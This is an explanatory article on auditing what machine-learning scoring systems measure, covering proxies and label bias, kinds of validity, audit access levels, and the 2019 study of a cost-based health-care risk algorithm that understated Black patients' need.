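# Auditing what machine learning systems measure and how their outputs are used

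## What does it mean to audit what a system measures?

Machine learning systems are programs that find statistical patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones. Banks use them to estimate who will repay a loan, courts use them to estimate which defendants will offend again, and employers use them to sort job applicants. The system produces a score for each case, which may be a number, a rank or a category. People often want to use the score to learn about something that no database records, such as ability or need. Developers therefore train the system on something that a database does record, and rely on the two being correlated.

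An audit is an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) adopts this general definition in its study of DNA-analysis software. In a measurement audit, the auditor checks whether the outcome the developer trained on, the score, and the way people use the score suit the system's stated purpose. A poor audit can do harm by lending credibility to a system that does not work, which critics call "audit washing".

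### From purpose to consequence

Suppose a company runs call centres and receives 20,000 applications a year for 1,500 jobs. It wants to hire people who will do the work well, without paying recruiters to read every application, so it buys a score from 0 to 100 for each applicant from a software firm. The software firm is the developer of the scoring system, and the company, which uses it, is the deployer. Problems can arise even at this stage, because the company may also want fewer resignations and cheaper recruitment, and one score may not serve all these goals.

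The construct is what the company wants to measure but cannot read directly from data, in this case job performance. Somebody has to decide whether a good agent is one who takes many calls or one whose callers never need to ring back. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, places this decision before any modelling, in a job analysis that must define the work, the abilities it requires and the criterion to predict. If a company skips the job analysis, it ends up with whatever construct its dataset happens to suit.

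The next element is the intended target, the outcome the system ought to predict given the decision it informs. For the call centre, that is how well an applicant would perform in the first year if hired. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) points out that nobody observes the job performance of rejected applicants. The target therefore has no recorded value for most of the 20,000 applicants.

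The label is the recorded outcome on which the developer trains and tests the model. Payroll records show whether each past hire was still employed after twelve months, so the developer uses retention as the label. Retention is then a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for the intended target. But some good agents leave because a bus route closes or a competitor pays more, and some bad ones stay for years. Such substitutions are common. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) found that data scientists typically make do with existing data, and trade validity against predictive performance, simplicity and cost.

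The model then learns which details of an application were associated with staying. These may include commuting distance or gaps in a CV, and the model learns only from people the company hired. Its output becomes the score, which can mean different things. A 70 might mean a 70 per cent chance of staying. The score is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the people who score 70 do stay, and the same holds at other levels. A 70 might also mean only that the applicant ranks above 70 per cent of the others, but a busy recruiter will probably read it as "good" in either case.

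The company decides to automatically reject everyone who scores below 40. Later, the training department starts using the same score to choose whom to coach. Both are downstream uses, which are any decisions or other systems that take the score as input, whether planned or not. These uses affect the rejected applicants, the make-up of the workforce, and the next version of the model, whose training data will include only people who passed the cutoff.

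*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) discusses a very similar case and separates three claims that managers tend to confuse: that the score forecasts retention, that a low score shows poor diligence, and that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. Good evidence for the first claim doesn't support the other two. Even the retention forecast may fail for applicants in general if the developer checked it only among people hired under the old process.

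### Measurement modelling

Social scientists have long faced this problem with intelligence, trust and social status. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) recounts the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl's argument that researchers must rely on indirect evidence to validate a measure of something they can't observe. Researchers use theory to predict what the construct should correlate with, what it should be distinct from and how stable it should be, then check whether the measure fits those predictions.

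Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this approach into computing under the name of measurement modelling. A measurement model is a statistical model that links an unobservable construct to observable data, and it always rests on assumptions. Their simplest example is height. If a person's true height is *h*, the *n*th reading with a ruler is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error of that reading. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings converges on *h*. That "if" is an assumption, and it can be false. On dating websites both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. Those errors depend on gender, and no amount of averaging removes them.

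The same treatment works for the job score. Here *q* is an employee's performance and *y* records whether they stayed a year. By training on *y* as if it were *q*, the developer in effect assumes that staying depends only on performance and chance. A more believable model makes *y* depend on *q*, the shift pattern, the commute and outside offers. Once this model is written down, an auditor can test it, for example by comparing retention among equally capable agents on day and night shifts. If those on the night shift leave at a higher rate, the label has label bias, a systematic difference between the label and the intended target. Collecting more records would not reduce this bias as it would random noise.

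Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms in the fairness literature come from such mismatches, and that computer scientists miss them because they treat the construct and its recorded proxy as the same thing. One of their cases is the British benefits system Universal Credit, which counted a claimant's income over a rolling one-month window. If two monthly pay cheques fell in one window, the system counted the claimant as having earned double. The assumption that each window holds one month's pay was easy to state, and the system's developers could have tested it by moving the start date.

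### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a statistical model of teacher effectiveness that rated a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that much in a year. The call centre's job score is unreliable in the same way if an applicant scores 35 with a CV in one file format and 62 with the same CV in another. Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. A score that counted the letters in an applicant's surname would be perfectly repeatable, but it would not measure their suitability for the job.

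Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct its makers say it does. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects and stress that it is a matter of degree and has to be supported by evidence and argument. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Holstein and colleagues, 2022) also draws on external validity, a concept from experimental research.

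| Kind of validity | What it asks | The job score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Experienced supervisors should find the top of the ranking believable. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Staying a year leaves out tact and accuracy, and brings in the commute. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | High scorers should also do well in a validated simulated call. |
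| Discriminant | Does it avoid capturing something else? | The score should not turn out to be a measure of childcare duties. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that the developer did not build into it? | It should forecast callers' satisfaction, which played no part in training. |
| External | Does it hold for other people, places and times? | A score built on hires in one city may fail in another. |
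| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Automatic rejection may shut out carers who would have done well. |

Hypothesis validity, the remaining aspect on Jacobs and Wallach's list, concerns whether the measurements support substantive hypotheses about the construct. It is so similar to predictive validity that some traditions merge the two. Evidence of convergent validity can mislead when two vendors' scores agree closely because both vendors trained on retention. That agreement doesn't show that either score measures the construct.

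US employment lawyers use some of these words differently. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) summarises the three forms of evidence that federal guidelines on hiring tests recognise. Criterion validity means that scores correlate with job outcomes such as sales figures. Content validity means that the test resembles the work, as a coding interview does. Construct validity means that the test captures a trait the job requires.

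### Carrying validity over to predictive algorithms

Coston and colleagues treat validity as a precondition for fairness and other values, because it is hard to say whether a system treats people fairly without knowing what it predicts. They sort the common threats to validity into three misalignments.

Attributes are misaligned when the model's inputs have no defensible connection to the outcome. One example is trying to predict criminality from photographs of faces. An input doesn't have to cause the outcome directly, but there should be a plausible link between them. For the call centre, a typing test clearly meets this standard, but the font of a CV doesn't.

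The retention problem is an example of a misaligned target. Coston and colleagues add that the decision itself often changes the outcome. A child-welfare agency that investigates a family may also help it, so a model trained on later outcomes can rate families as low-risk when they were safe because the agency intervened. The call centre's records would be misleading in the same way if it had given extra coaching to hires who looked weak.

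Populations are misaligned when the people in the data differ from the people the system will be used to assess. Lenders see defaults only on loans they approved. In one study of consumer lending, disparities between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. The call centre has outcomes for the 1,500 applicants it hires each year but not for the other 18,500.

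Coston and colleagues suggest identifying the intended target by imagining what one would ask an oracle who could answer anything about the future. For a child-welfare hotline, the question might be whether this child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The agency then compares its available records with that question. Repeat calls to the hotline are recorded for every family, but people sometimes call when there has been no harm, and they call more often about poor families and families of colour. Removal from home is a more serious event, but the agency observes it only for families it chose to investigate. Neither record measures what the agency wants to predict, and each differs from it in its own way. Coston and colleagues present their protocol as a skeleton that still needs work with practitioners, and they do not think answering its questions is enough to justify using an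 algorithm.

### Why accuracy and equal error rates are not enough

An accuracy test compares scores with labels, and a comparison of error rates does this separately for each group. The job score can pass both tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that the auditor looks at 200 past hires and has also had experienced staff grade recordings of their calls.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Past hires | 100 | 100 |
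| Stayed a year | 60 | 60 |
| Stayers with a low score | 6 | 6 |
| Leavers with a low score | 36 | 36 |
| Did the job well | 60 | 80 |
| Did the job well but had a low score | 6 | 24 |

The score sorts stayers from leavers correctly for 90 of every 100 people in both groups, with identical error rates. Yet 20 of the women who left were good at the job and went because the shifts clashed with school hours. The model gave 18 of them low scores, which were correct as forecasts of leaving. It also wrongly gave low scores to six capable women who stayed, so the cut-off would turn away 30 per cent of the capable women, compared with 10 per cent of the capable men. Neither standard test could have detected this, because the label is the only information about performance that either test uses.

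Coston (2026) points out in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that testing against the same proxy can approve a system that predicts the proxy accurately but is invalid for the target. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports evidence of this from real hiring data. Sariola and colleagues analysed a large study of age discrimination and found that classifiers that looked unbiased on conventional metrics still had a disparity of 10 per cent after label bias in the test data was corrected. In some conditions, the direction of the measured discrimination reversed. Developers commonly adjust the model when a fairness metric shows a gap, but when validity fails, they have to ask what they were trying to predict and whether it is predictable at all.

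### What an auditor can learn from different levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms for the access an auditor has. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and look at outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor can also inspect some of the system's internal workings, and with white-box access, all of them. Outside-the-box access covers surrounding material, such as training data, documentation, internal test results and deployment details.

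An auditor can learn something about what a system measures from its outputs alone, by submitting the same application twice to test reliability, or by changing one detail and checking how the output changes. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* describes the classic version, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented CVs that were identical except for the name. White-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. But that evidence can leave questions about validity and use unanswered. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found evidence of adverse impact in recommendations from the hiring vendor pymetrics, but the researchers had no external measure of applicant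 quality or of the model's validity, and did not know how hiring managers used the recommendations.

An auditor who has outputs linked to outcomes can compute accuracy, calibration and error rates. If the outcomes include something other than the label, such as graded calls, the auditor can also check whether people with equal scores perform equally well. These results depend heavily on the state of the data. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one for repeat offending and one for health coverage, and found that common ways of trimming and anonymising individual records could greatly increase the error in simple comparisons between groups.

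More data can sometimes make up for a lack of access to a model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and then had neural networks estimate the gap between each one's average predictions for two groups. The number of queries and the size of the estimating network mattered more than access to the classifier's internals. That access was decisive for a different task, detecting when a developer had swapped in the response to another input. The group gap depends only on outputs, though, and an auditor could not learn whether retention is a good stand-in for performance by querying the job score, however many times.

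To find out what a system measures, an auditor needs the training data and the objective, the quantity that training optimises. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, observe that outside researchers can document a disparity but struggle to explain it. Because they had the inputs, outputs, outcomes and objective, they could trace a disparity in health care to a model that predicted cost instead of illness. White-box access in the narrow sense may not be enough, since it typically leaves out the training data. An auditor of the job score would learn more from the line in the developer's specification that defines success as "on payroll at day 365" than from all the model's weights. To learn how recruiters treat a score of 41, the auditor would have to go to the deployer, because the developer's files will not show it.

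Threat-model-based assessment starts with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm with or through a system, by which steps, and with what result. Assessors then test whether the system makes those steps possible and whether safeguards would stop them. OpenAI requires an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm before it tracks a capability in this way, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

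## How can an accurate model predict the wrong thing?

The 2019 audit by Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for care management. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments, to try to prevent emergencies. They are expensive and places are limited, so hospitals use a score to find the patients who need them most. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified the seller as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. The algorithm predicted its label well, and equally well for Black and White patients, but it was a poor guide to who was ill.

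### The patients and the score

The researchers studied primary care patients whom a large academic hospital had enrolled in risk-based contracts between 2013 and 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. All were insured, 71.2 per cent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65.

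The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent their doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling the patient.

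### One test with two outcomes

The researchers tested whether the same score meant the same thing for both groups. In symbols, they checked whether

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

where R is the score, Y is an outcome in the following year, and E[Y | R] is the average of Y among patients with that score. This is a form of calibration test. An auditor can run it with any outcome as Y, and the result depends heavily on which one they choose.

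The first check compared the algorithm's scores with patients' later costs, which the algorithm was trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. These differences are only 3 or 4 per cent, so an auditor who checked only cost would have passed the algorithm.

They then kept the same scores but used health as Y, measured by the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be considerably sicker, on average, than White patients to be enrolled automatically.

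Clinical measurements showed the same pattern. At a given score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier clinical studies, the researchers estimated that the blood pressure gap corresponds to a 7.6 per cent difference in mortality and the HbA1c gap to a 30 per cent difference.

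Black patients were much sicker than White patients, with 1.90 active conditions on average against 1.20, and neither the spending nor the scores fully reflected this. Simple averages of scores and costs would have been misleading. Black patients' average score was slightly higher than White patients' (the 52nd percentile against the 50th), and so was their average cost ($8,442 against $7,540). Someone looking only at these figures might have thought that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

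### Why equal costs meant unequal health

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. The gap was still $1,144 after adjusting for which conditions patients had, not just how many. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

A simplified model shows why this makes a good cost forecast a biased measure of health. Suppose a White patient with *h* conditions costs *kh* dollars a year on average, and a Black patient with *h* conditions costs *kh* − *d*. An accurate cost model gives two patients the same score if their expected costs are equal, which means that

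kh_B − d = kh_W, and therefore h_B − h_W = d/k

The Black patient with that score has *d*/*k* more conditions than the White patient. This gap disappears only if *d* is zero, no matter how precisely the model predicts costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues did not establish why spending was lower, but they discuss two likely explanations. Poverty makes it harder to get care, even for people with insurance, because they may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children. Race may also affect care directly, through discrimination or lack of trust. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, in which those with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

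### Changing only the label

If the label caused the problem, a different label should reduce it. The researchers trained three new models in the same way to predict different outcomes: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. They trained the models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. As in the original algorithm, they left race out of the inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which other inputs such a model should use, based on the same case.

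The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores. The middle columns show these patients' share of all costs or conditions in the test population.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
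| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top-risk group nearly doubled, from 14.1 per cent with the cost label to 26.7 per cent with the chronic-conditions label. The models differed much less in how well they identified patients with high costs or many conditions. A developer who compared only their predictive performance could reasonably have chosen any of the three without noticing how much the choice affected Black patients.

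### Where the figure of 46.5 per cent comes from

People often quote another pair of numbers from the study, a rise in the Black share from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The rise comes from a simulation in which the researchers didn't train a new model, but *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, for example, attributes it to replacing the cost proxy.

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" reports a simulation that began with a commercial algorithm's scores and the 97th-percentile threshold. The simulation compared White patients above the threshold with Black patients below it, and gave the White patient's place to the Black patient if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions. It repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, by which point 46.5 per cent of the selected group was Black.

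The simulation shows how large the disparity is. A hospital could not reproduce its result by changing the label, because the swaps relied on patients' actual health in the year the score was supposed to predict. The 26.7 per cent figure is a better guide to what a new label could do, since it comes from a model that forecast health from the previous year's data. Both percentages are the share of the selected group who are Black, not the share of Black patients who would receive help.

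### How much doctors corrected

Doctors had the final say over many enrolments, so they could in principle have made up for the algorithm's errors. Enrolled patients accounted for 1.3 per cent of the observations, and 19.2 per cent of those enrolled were Black. To see how much doctors had contributed, the researchers simulated enrolling patients at random within each score level, at the same rate as in the real data. The simulated group was 18.3 per cent Black, which was not significantly different from the real figure.

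Having doctors review the scores did little to fix the problem, though they could have corrected much more. When the researchers instead selected the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, 26.9 per cent of those selected were Black. When they ignored the original score and selected the patients with the worst predicted health overall, the share was 29.2 per cent. Doctors' judgement may not explain all of the shortfall, because enrolment also depended on administrative factors such as where a patient received primary care.

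### Turning the study into a procedure

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) gives organisations four steps for running similar audits. It calls the intended target the "ideal target" and the label the "actual target".

1. **List the algorithms in use.** The list should include simple scoring rules as well as machine learning models. Staff may not think of a tool as an algorithm, so the auditor should ask open questions about how they make decisions, and can search databases for fields with names like "risk" or "index". A senior executive should be responsible for keeping the list up to date.
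2. **Screen each one for bias.** The auditor writes down what the algorithm should predict and what it actually predicts, then tests it against both.
3. **Retrain the algorithm or stop using it.** The first thing to try is a label closer to the intended target. If no suitable data exist, the organisation can collect some. If that fails too, it should suspend the algorithm.
4. **Prevent the problem from returning.** This means documenting each algorithm's target and performance, repeating the audits, giving staff a way to report concerns, and making a permanent team responsible for all of it.

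The second step can be difficult even before any statistical analysis. In the playbook's example, the head of a population health team calls a tool a "risk engine" but cannot say which variable it predicts. The auditor learns from the developer's promotional materials that it predicts next year's health care costs. The auditor then has to ask what decision the tool informs to work out what it should predict.

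Obermeyer and colleagues recommend testing a model with a graph that plots the average of the intended target against the score percentile, with a separate line for each group. If the lines are apart, people with the same score have different average levels of need depending on their group. The auditor can also run a statistical test at the organisation's cutoff. If the organisation has no records of race, the auditor can estimate it from surnames and addresses, though these estimates work better for comparing groups than for classifying individuals.

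The right measure of error depends on the decision. The playbook describes an audit of emergency department triage, where staff decide who needs a rapid first assessment. The auditors focused on missed cases because making a critically ill patient wait can be disastrous, while assessing someone who turns out to be fine does little harm. They asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would not want to miss, then looked for those conditions in patients' records. The existing triage index caught them much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients.

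In a diabetes example from the third step, an organisation wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with high blood sugar, but many patients had never been tested. A model trained on all patients would in effect have treated the untested ones as healthy. The organisation instead trained the model only on tested patients, used it to predict risk among the untested, and planned to send home-testing kits to those with the highest predictions.

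*To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, a Brookings article by three of the people behind the playbook, argues that regulators can run the main test with only an algorithm's scores and data on the outcome that matters. But someone still has to decide what the intended target is, which no automated check can do.

### How well does the finding hold up?

One objection is that the algorithm did what it was built to do. The news report *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm* quotes a statement from Optum saying the study had confirmed that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". It was also reasonable to care about cost, since the programme was partly meant to save money. If a hospital used the score only to forecast its budget, the cost label would be appropriate.

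The hospital used the model's prediction of total cost to decide who got extra care, but total cost was a weak choice for that purpose even on financial grounds. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes increase spending on primary care and home help, and save money mainly by preventing crises. A hospital that wants those savings should look for patients with avoidable costs. In the retraining experiment, the avoidable-cost model was the best at finding these patients, and its top-risk group was 21 per cent Black. Even the chronic-conditions model did almost as well on avoidable costs as the total-cost model, at 18.2 per cent against 18.7 per cent.

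Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that testing whether a measure captures its construct doesn't settle whether that construct is the right one to use. A cost score can be a valid measure of cost even when cost is the wrong thing to measure. An audit of the care-management score has to start from the decision about who gets help, because the developer's description of the target may not fit that decision.

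A more serious limitation is that the study uses need as its standard without testing whether the sickest patients gain the most from care management, as health systems assume. Some very sick patients may already have excellent care, while some with fewer conditions might benefit greatly from a nurse's help. The study shows that the score understated Black patients' need relative to White patients', but not how much healthier anyone would have been if the hospital had allocated places differently. To find out, researchers would need to estimate the programme's effect on different kinds of patients, ideally with a randomised trial.

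In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) argue that health algorithms should be judged by their effects on people's lives. They accept the 2019 study as a clear case of label bias, but also show that predicting benefit has its own problems. Some lung cancer models estimate how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, partly because of social conditions, so critics worry that such a model could give them lower priority.

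The health measures in the audit may be biased too. Patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, and the same barriers that reduce spending can keep them from doing so. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this in the playbook, noting that even blood pressure is recorded only for people who turn up. If Black patients' illnesses were more likely to go unrecorded, the true gap in health would be larger than the study found. That would strengthen the audit's conclusion, but the retrained model would learn to overlook the same undiagnosed patients. The playbook therefore recommends checking several measures of health, as the original study did with its laboratory results.

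A score can be unfair even if the model isn't trained to predict cost. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, uses a score that predicts hospitalisation and death. According to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, an unpublished analysis suggested that the score identifies too few of the Black veterans at high risk of dying within a year. One possible reason is that the model relies heavily on age, and Black veterans tend to die younger.

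The original data came from a single hospital, but the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and found the same kind of bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients.

A cost model doesn't necessarily have this problem. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, ran a similar test on two cost-prediction models sold by their own employer, the actuarial firm Milliman. They used Medicare data on 135,247 Black patients and an equal number of White patients of similar ages. In the top 3 per cent of scores from one model, Black patients had 21.5 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 21.7. The other model showed no meaningful gap either.

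Rode and Leida suggest that their models avoided the bias partly because they don't use past costs as an input. Another possible explanation is that their sample lacked the spending gap that caused the bias in the 2019 study, at least by a crude measure. Black and White patients had almost the same number of recorded conditions (9.4 and 9.3), but Black patients cost slightly more, at $978 a month against $915.

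The Milliman test was also less demanding because it had no laboratory results and used diagnoses in insurance claims both to calculate the scores and to measure health afterwards. An illness that never appeared in the claims would lower both the patient's score and the later measure of illness, so the test could miss that the score was too low. Rode and Leida acknowledge that unrecorded diagnoses could cause bias. Their result is a good reason to test each model on the population it serves, but it is weak evidence that cost is generally a safe proxy for need.

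### What has changed since 2019

Soon after the researchers shared their results, the manufacturer worked with them on a fix. They kept the algorithm's inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. In the manufacturer's national data, this cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84 per cent, from 48,772 to 7,758. The 2019 paper describes this as a first step, and the researchers hoped the improvements would reach a future version of the product. Obermeyer also said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that he hoped developers would run basic audits before using their products on patients.

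Some health organisations have since run their own audits. The playbook draws on work with insurers, hospitals and technology companies, including the triage and diabetes projects. Obermeyer and colleagues report that mismatched labels were the most common cause of bias they encountered. The organisations chose to work with them, so this finding can't be used to estimate how common the problem is across health care.

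Regulators reacted quickly at first. In October 2019, New York's Department of Financial Services told UnitedHealth to either show that the algorithm was not biased or stop using it, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*.

In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) updated its regulations against discrimination in health care. The new rule (Federal Register, 2024) has a section on "patient care decision support tools". These include simple triage flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. Health organisations had until May 2025 to comply with duties that include making reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools. But the American College of Radiology warned in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that staff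 reorganisation and changing priorities at HHS had made enforcement uncertain.

A court later struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. In June 2026, HHS (2026) announced that the core protections remained in effect. In a separate rule that year, however, the department stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). A policy has a disparate impact when it appears neutral but harms one group more than another. The care-management algorithm is an example, because it didn't use race as an input and the evidence against it was its unequal effect.

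## In what ways can a recorded label depart from the intended target?

The cost label in the care-management algorithm was a biased measure of need because spending depends on access to care as well as illness. But a label can mislead even when every entry is correct and measures the right kind of outcome. For example, a hospital may have accurate records of which patients died and still train a model whose recommendations to doctors are dangerous.

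*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies five sources of bias in prediction targets using causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first influences the second. The variables are the recorded information a model can use, the unrecorded information that only a human decision maker has (such as what a caller said on the phone), the decision, the intended target and the label.

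### Five sources of bias

Outcome measurement error is another name for label bias.

target → label ← other influences

The call centre's retention label has this fault. So do ratings of whether online comments are "toxic", which can vary with the rater and the instructions given.

The other four sources matter only when the decision can affect the outcome, as it can in most real uses. But Guerdan and colleagues note that laboratory studies of how people use algorithmic advice often set tasks such as judging the nutritional content of food. The participant's decision doesn't change the food, so these studies can't show how people cope with those four sources.

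Intervention effects occur when the decision changes the outcome, as when a child-welfare investigation makes a family safer.

decision → target and label

The agency wants to know what would happen if it did nothing, but it has no record of that for the families it investigated. Similarly, a lender wants to know what would happen if it granted a loan, but it can't observe that for the applicants it rejected.

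With selective labels, the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome at all.

decision → whether a label exists

A court can observe whether a defendant misses a hearing only if the judge released that defendant. If judges released people at random, the missing outcomes would only shrink the dataset, since the released defendants would still resemble those detained.

Judges don't release people at random, and this leads to selection bias.

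recorded and unrecorded information → decision → which outcomes are on file

Some groups have far fewer recorded outcomes than others. According to Guerdan and colleagues, models that predict re-arrest perform worse for groups that courts have historically denied bail.

Confounding bias arises when unrecorded information affects both the decision and the outcome.

decision ← unrecorded information → target

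For instance, a judge may release a defendant whose family has come to court and promised to help. If family support also reduces reoffending, the released defendants will do better than others with the same file. A model that uses only the file will then underestimate the risk that defendants without that support will reoffend. An analyst can often correct for selection on recorded information by comparing similar cases, but this doesn't work when the information was never recorded.

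Several of these problems can occur together. Guerdan and colleagues divide model building into measurement, in which developers choose a label to represent the target, and prediction, in which they train a model to forecast that label. Accuracy on held-out data tests only the prediction step. Guerdan and colleagues list five published methods for combining human and machine judgement that skip measurement by assuming the label and the target are the same.

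### Two districts with the same offence rate

A hypothetical example shows how much damage measurement error can do on its own. Northside and Southside each have 2,000 residents, and in each district 400 of them, or 20 per cent, commit an offence every year. Police arrest half of the offenders in Northside and a quarter of those in Southside.

A model that predicts arrests perfectly from a person's district will give Northside residents a risk of 10 per cent and Southside residents a risk of 5 per cent. Both figures are correct for arrests, but a court that detained everyone with a risk above 8 per cent would detain every defendant from Northside and none from Southside, even though residents of the two districts are equally likely to offend.

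An auditor who knew the arrest rates could undo the error by dividing 10 per cent by a half and 5 per cent by a quarter. But police files don't contain the offences police missed, so the auditor needs another source. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel cite two studies that used one. Researchers in Seattle used surveys and fieldwork to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that concentrating police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people than for white people who did the same thing. Another team measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that speeding ticket rates still varied between neighbourhoods after adjusting for how much people sped.

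### When an informative feature makes a model worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove that giving a model every available input can make its predictions worse when the label is biased. Developers commonly do this on the theory that inputs that don't help will have no effect.

Suppose that the model for the two districts also takes as input whether police arrested each resident last year, and that the same 400 people in each district offend every year. The table covers the residents who were not arrested last year.

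| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with no arrest last year | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| Offenders among them | 200 (11.1%) | 300 (15.8%) |
| Expected arrests among them this year | 100 (5.6%) | 75 (3.9%) |

A clean record is weaker evidence of good behaviour in Southside, where police miss more offenders. Southside residents with clean records are therefore more likely to offend than their Northside counterparts, but less likely to be arrested by the end of the year. If a model that predicts arrest has district as an input, it ranks the two groups in the wrong order for offending. Without that input, it gives both groups the same risk of 4.7 per cent, which is better than reversing their order.

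Across all 4,000 residents, adding the district reduces the mean squared error for arrests, the only error a developer can see, from 0.0599 to 0.0588. It raises the error for offences from 0.1408 to 0.1422.

The general result needs a little notation. Let Y* be the target, Y the label, X the existing inputs and W the extra feature. The simple model predicts Ŷ_X = E[Y | X], and the complex model predicts Ŷ_XW = E[Y | X, W]. Then

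E[(Ŷ_XW − Y*)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − Y*)²] = V − 2C

V is how much the extra feature reduces the squared error on the label, and it is never negative. C is the average covariance between the complex model's prediction and the target among people with the same X. It measures whether the new information moves predictions towards the target or away from it.

This holds because the complex prediction is the simple one plus an adjustment, Δ, that averages zero among people with the same X. So expanding the square leaves E[Δ²], which is V, minus 2E[ΔY*], which is 2C.

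If C is zero or negative, the feature increases the error on the target by at least as much as it reduces the error on the label. For a single feature that enters the prediction linearly, this happens when, holding the other features fixed, the feature is correlated with the label but is either uncorrelated with the target or correlated with it in the opposite direction.

Opposite signs always cause harm, but a feature with a weak correlation in the right direction can also increase the error on the target, because the formula implies that this error rises whenever C is less than half of V. If the label is the target plus independent random noise, C equals V and the extra feature reduces the error on the target, as the conventional advice assumes.

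The signs can differ because an arrest record has two causes, a person's behaviour and the level of policing. Statisticians call such a variable a collider. If two people have the same record and one lives under heavier policing, that person has probably offended less, because fewer offences lead to the same record there. This difference can disappear if the heavily policed district also has a much higher offence rate.

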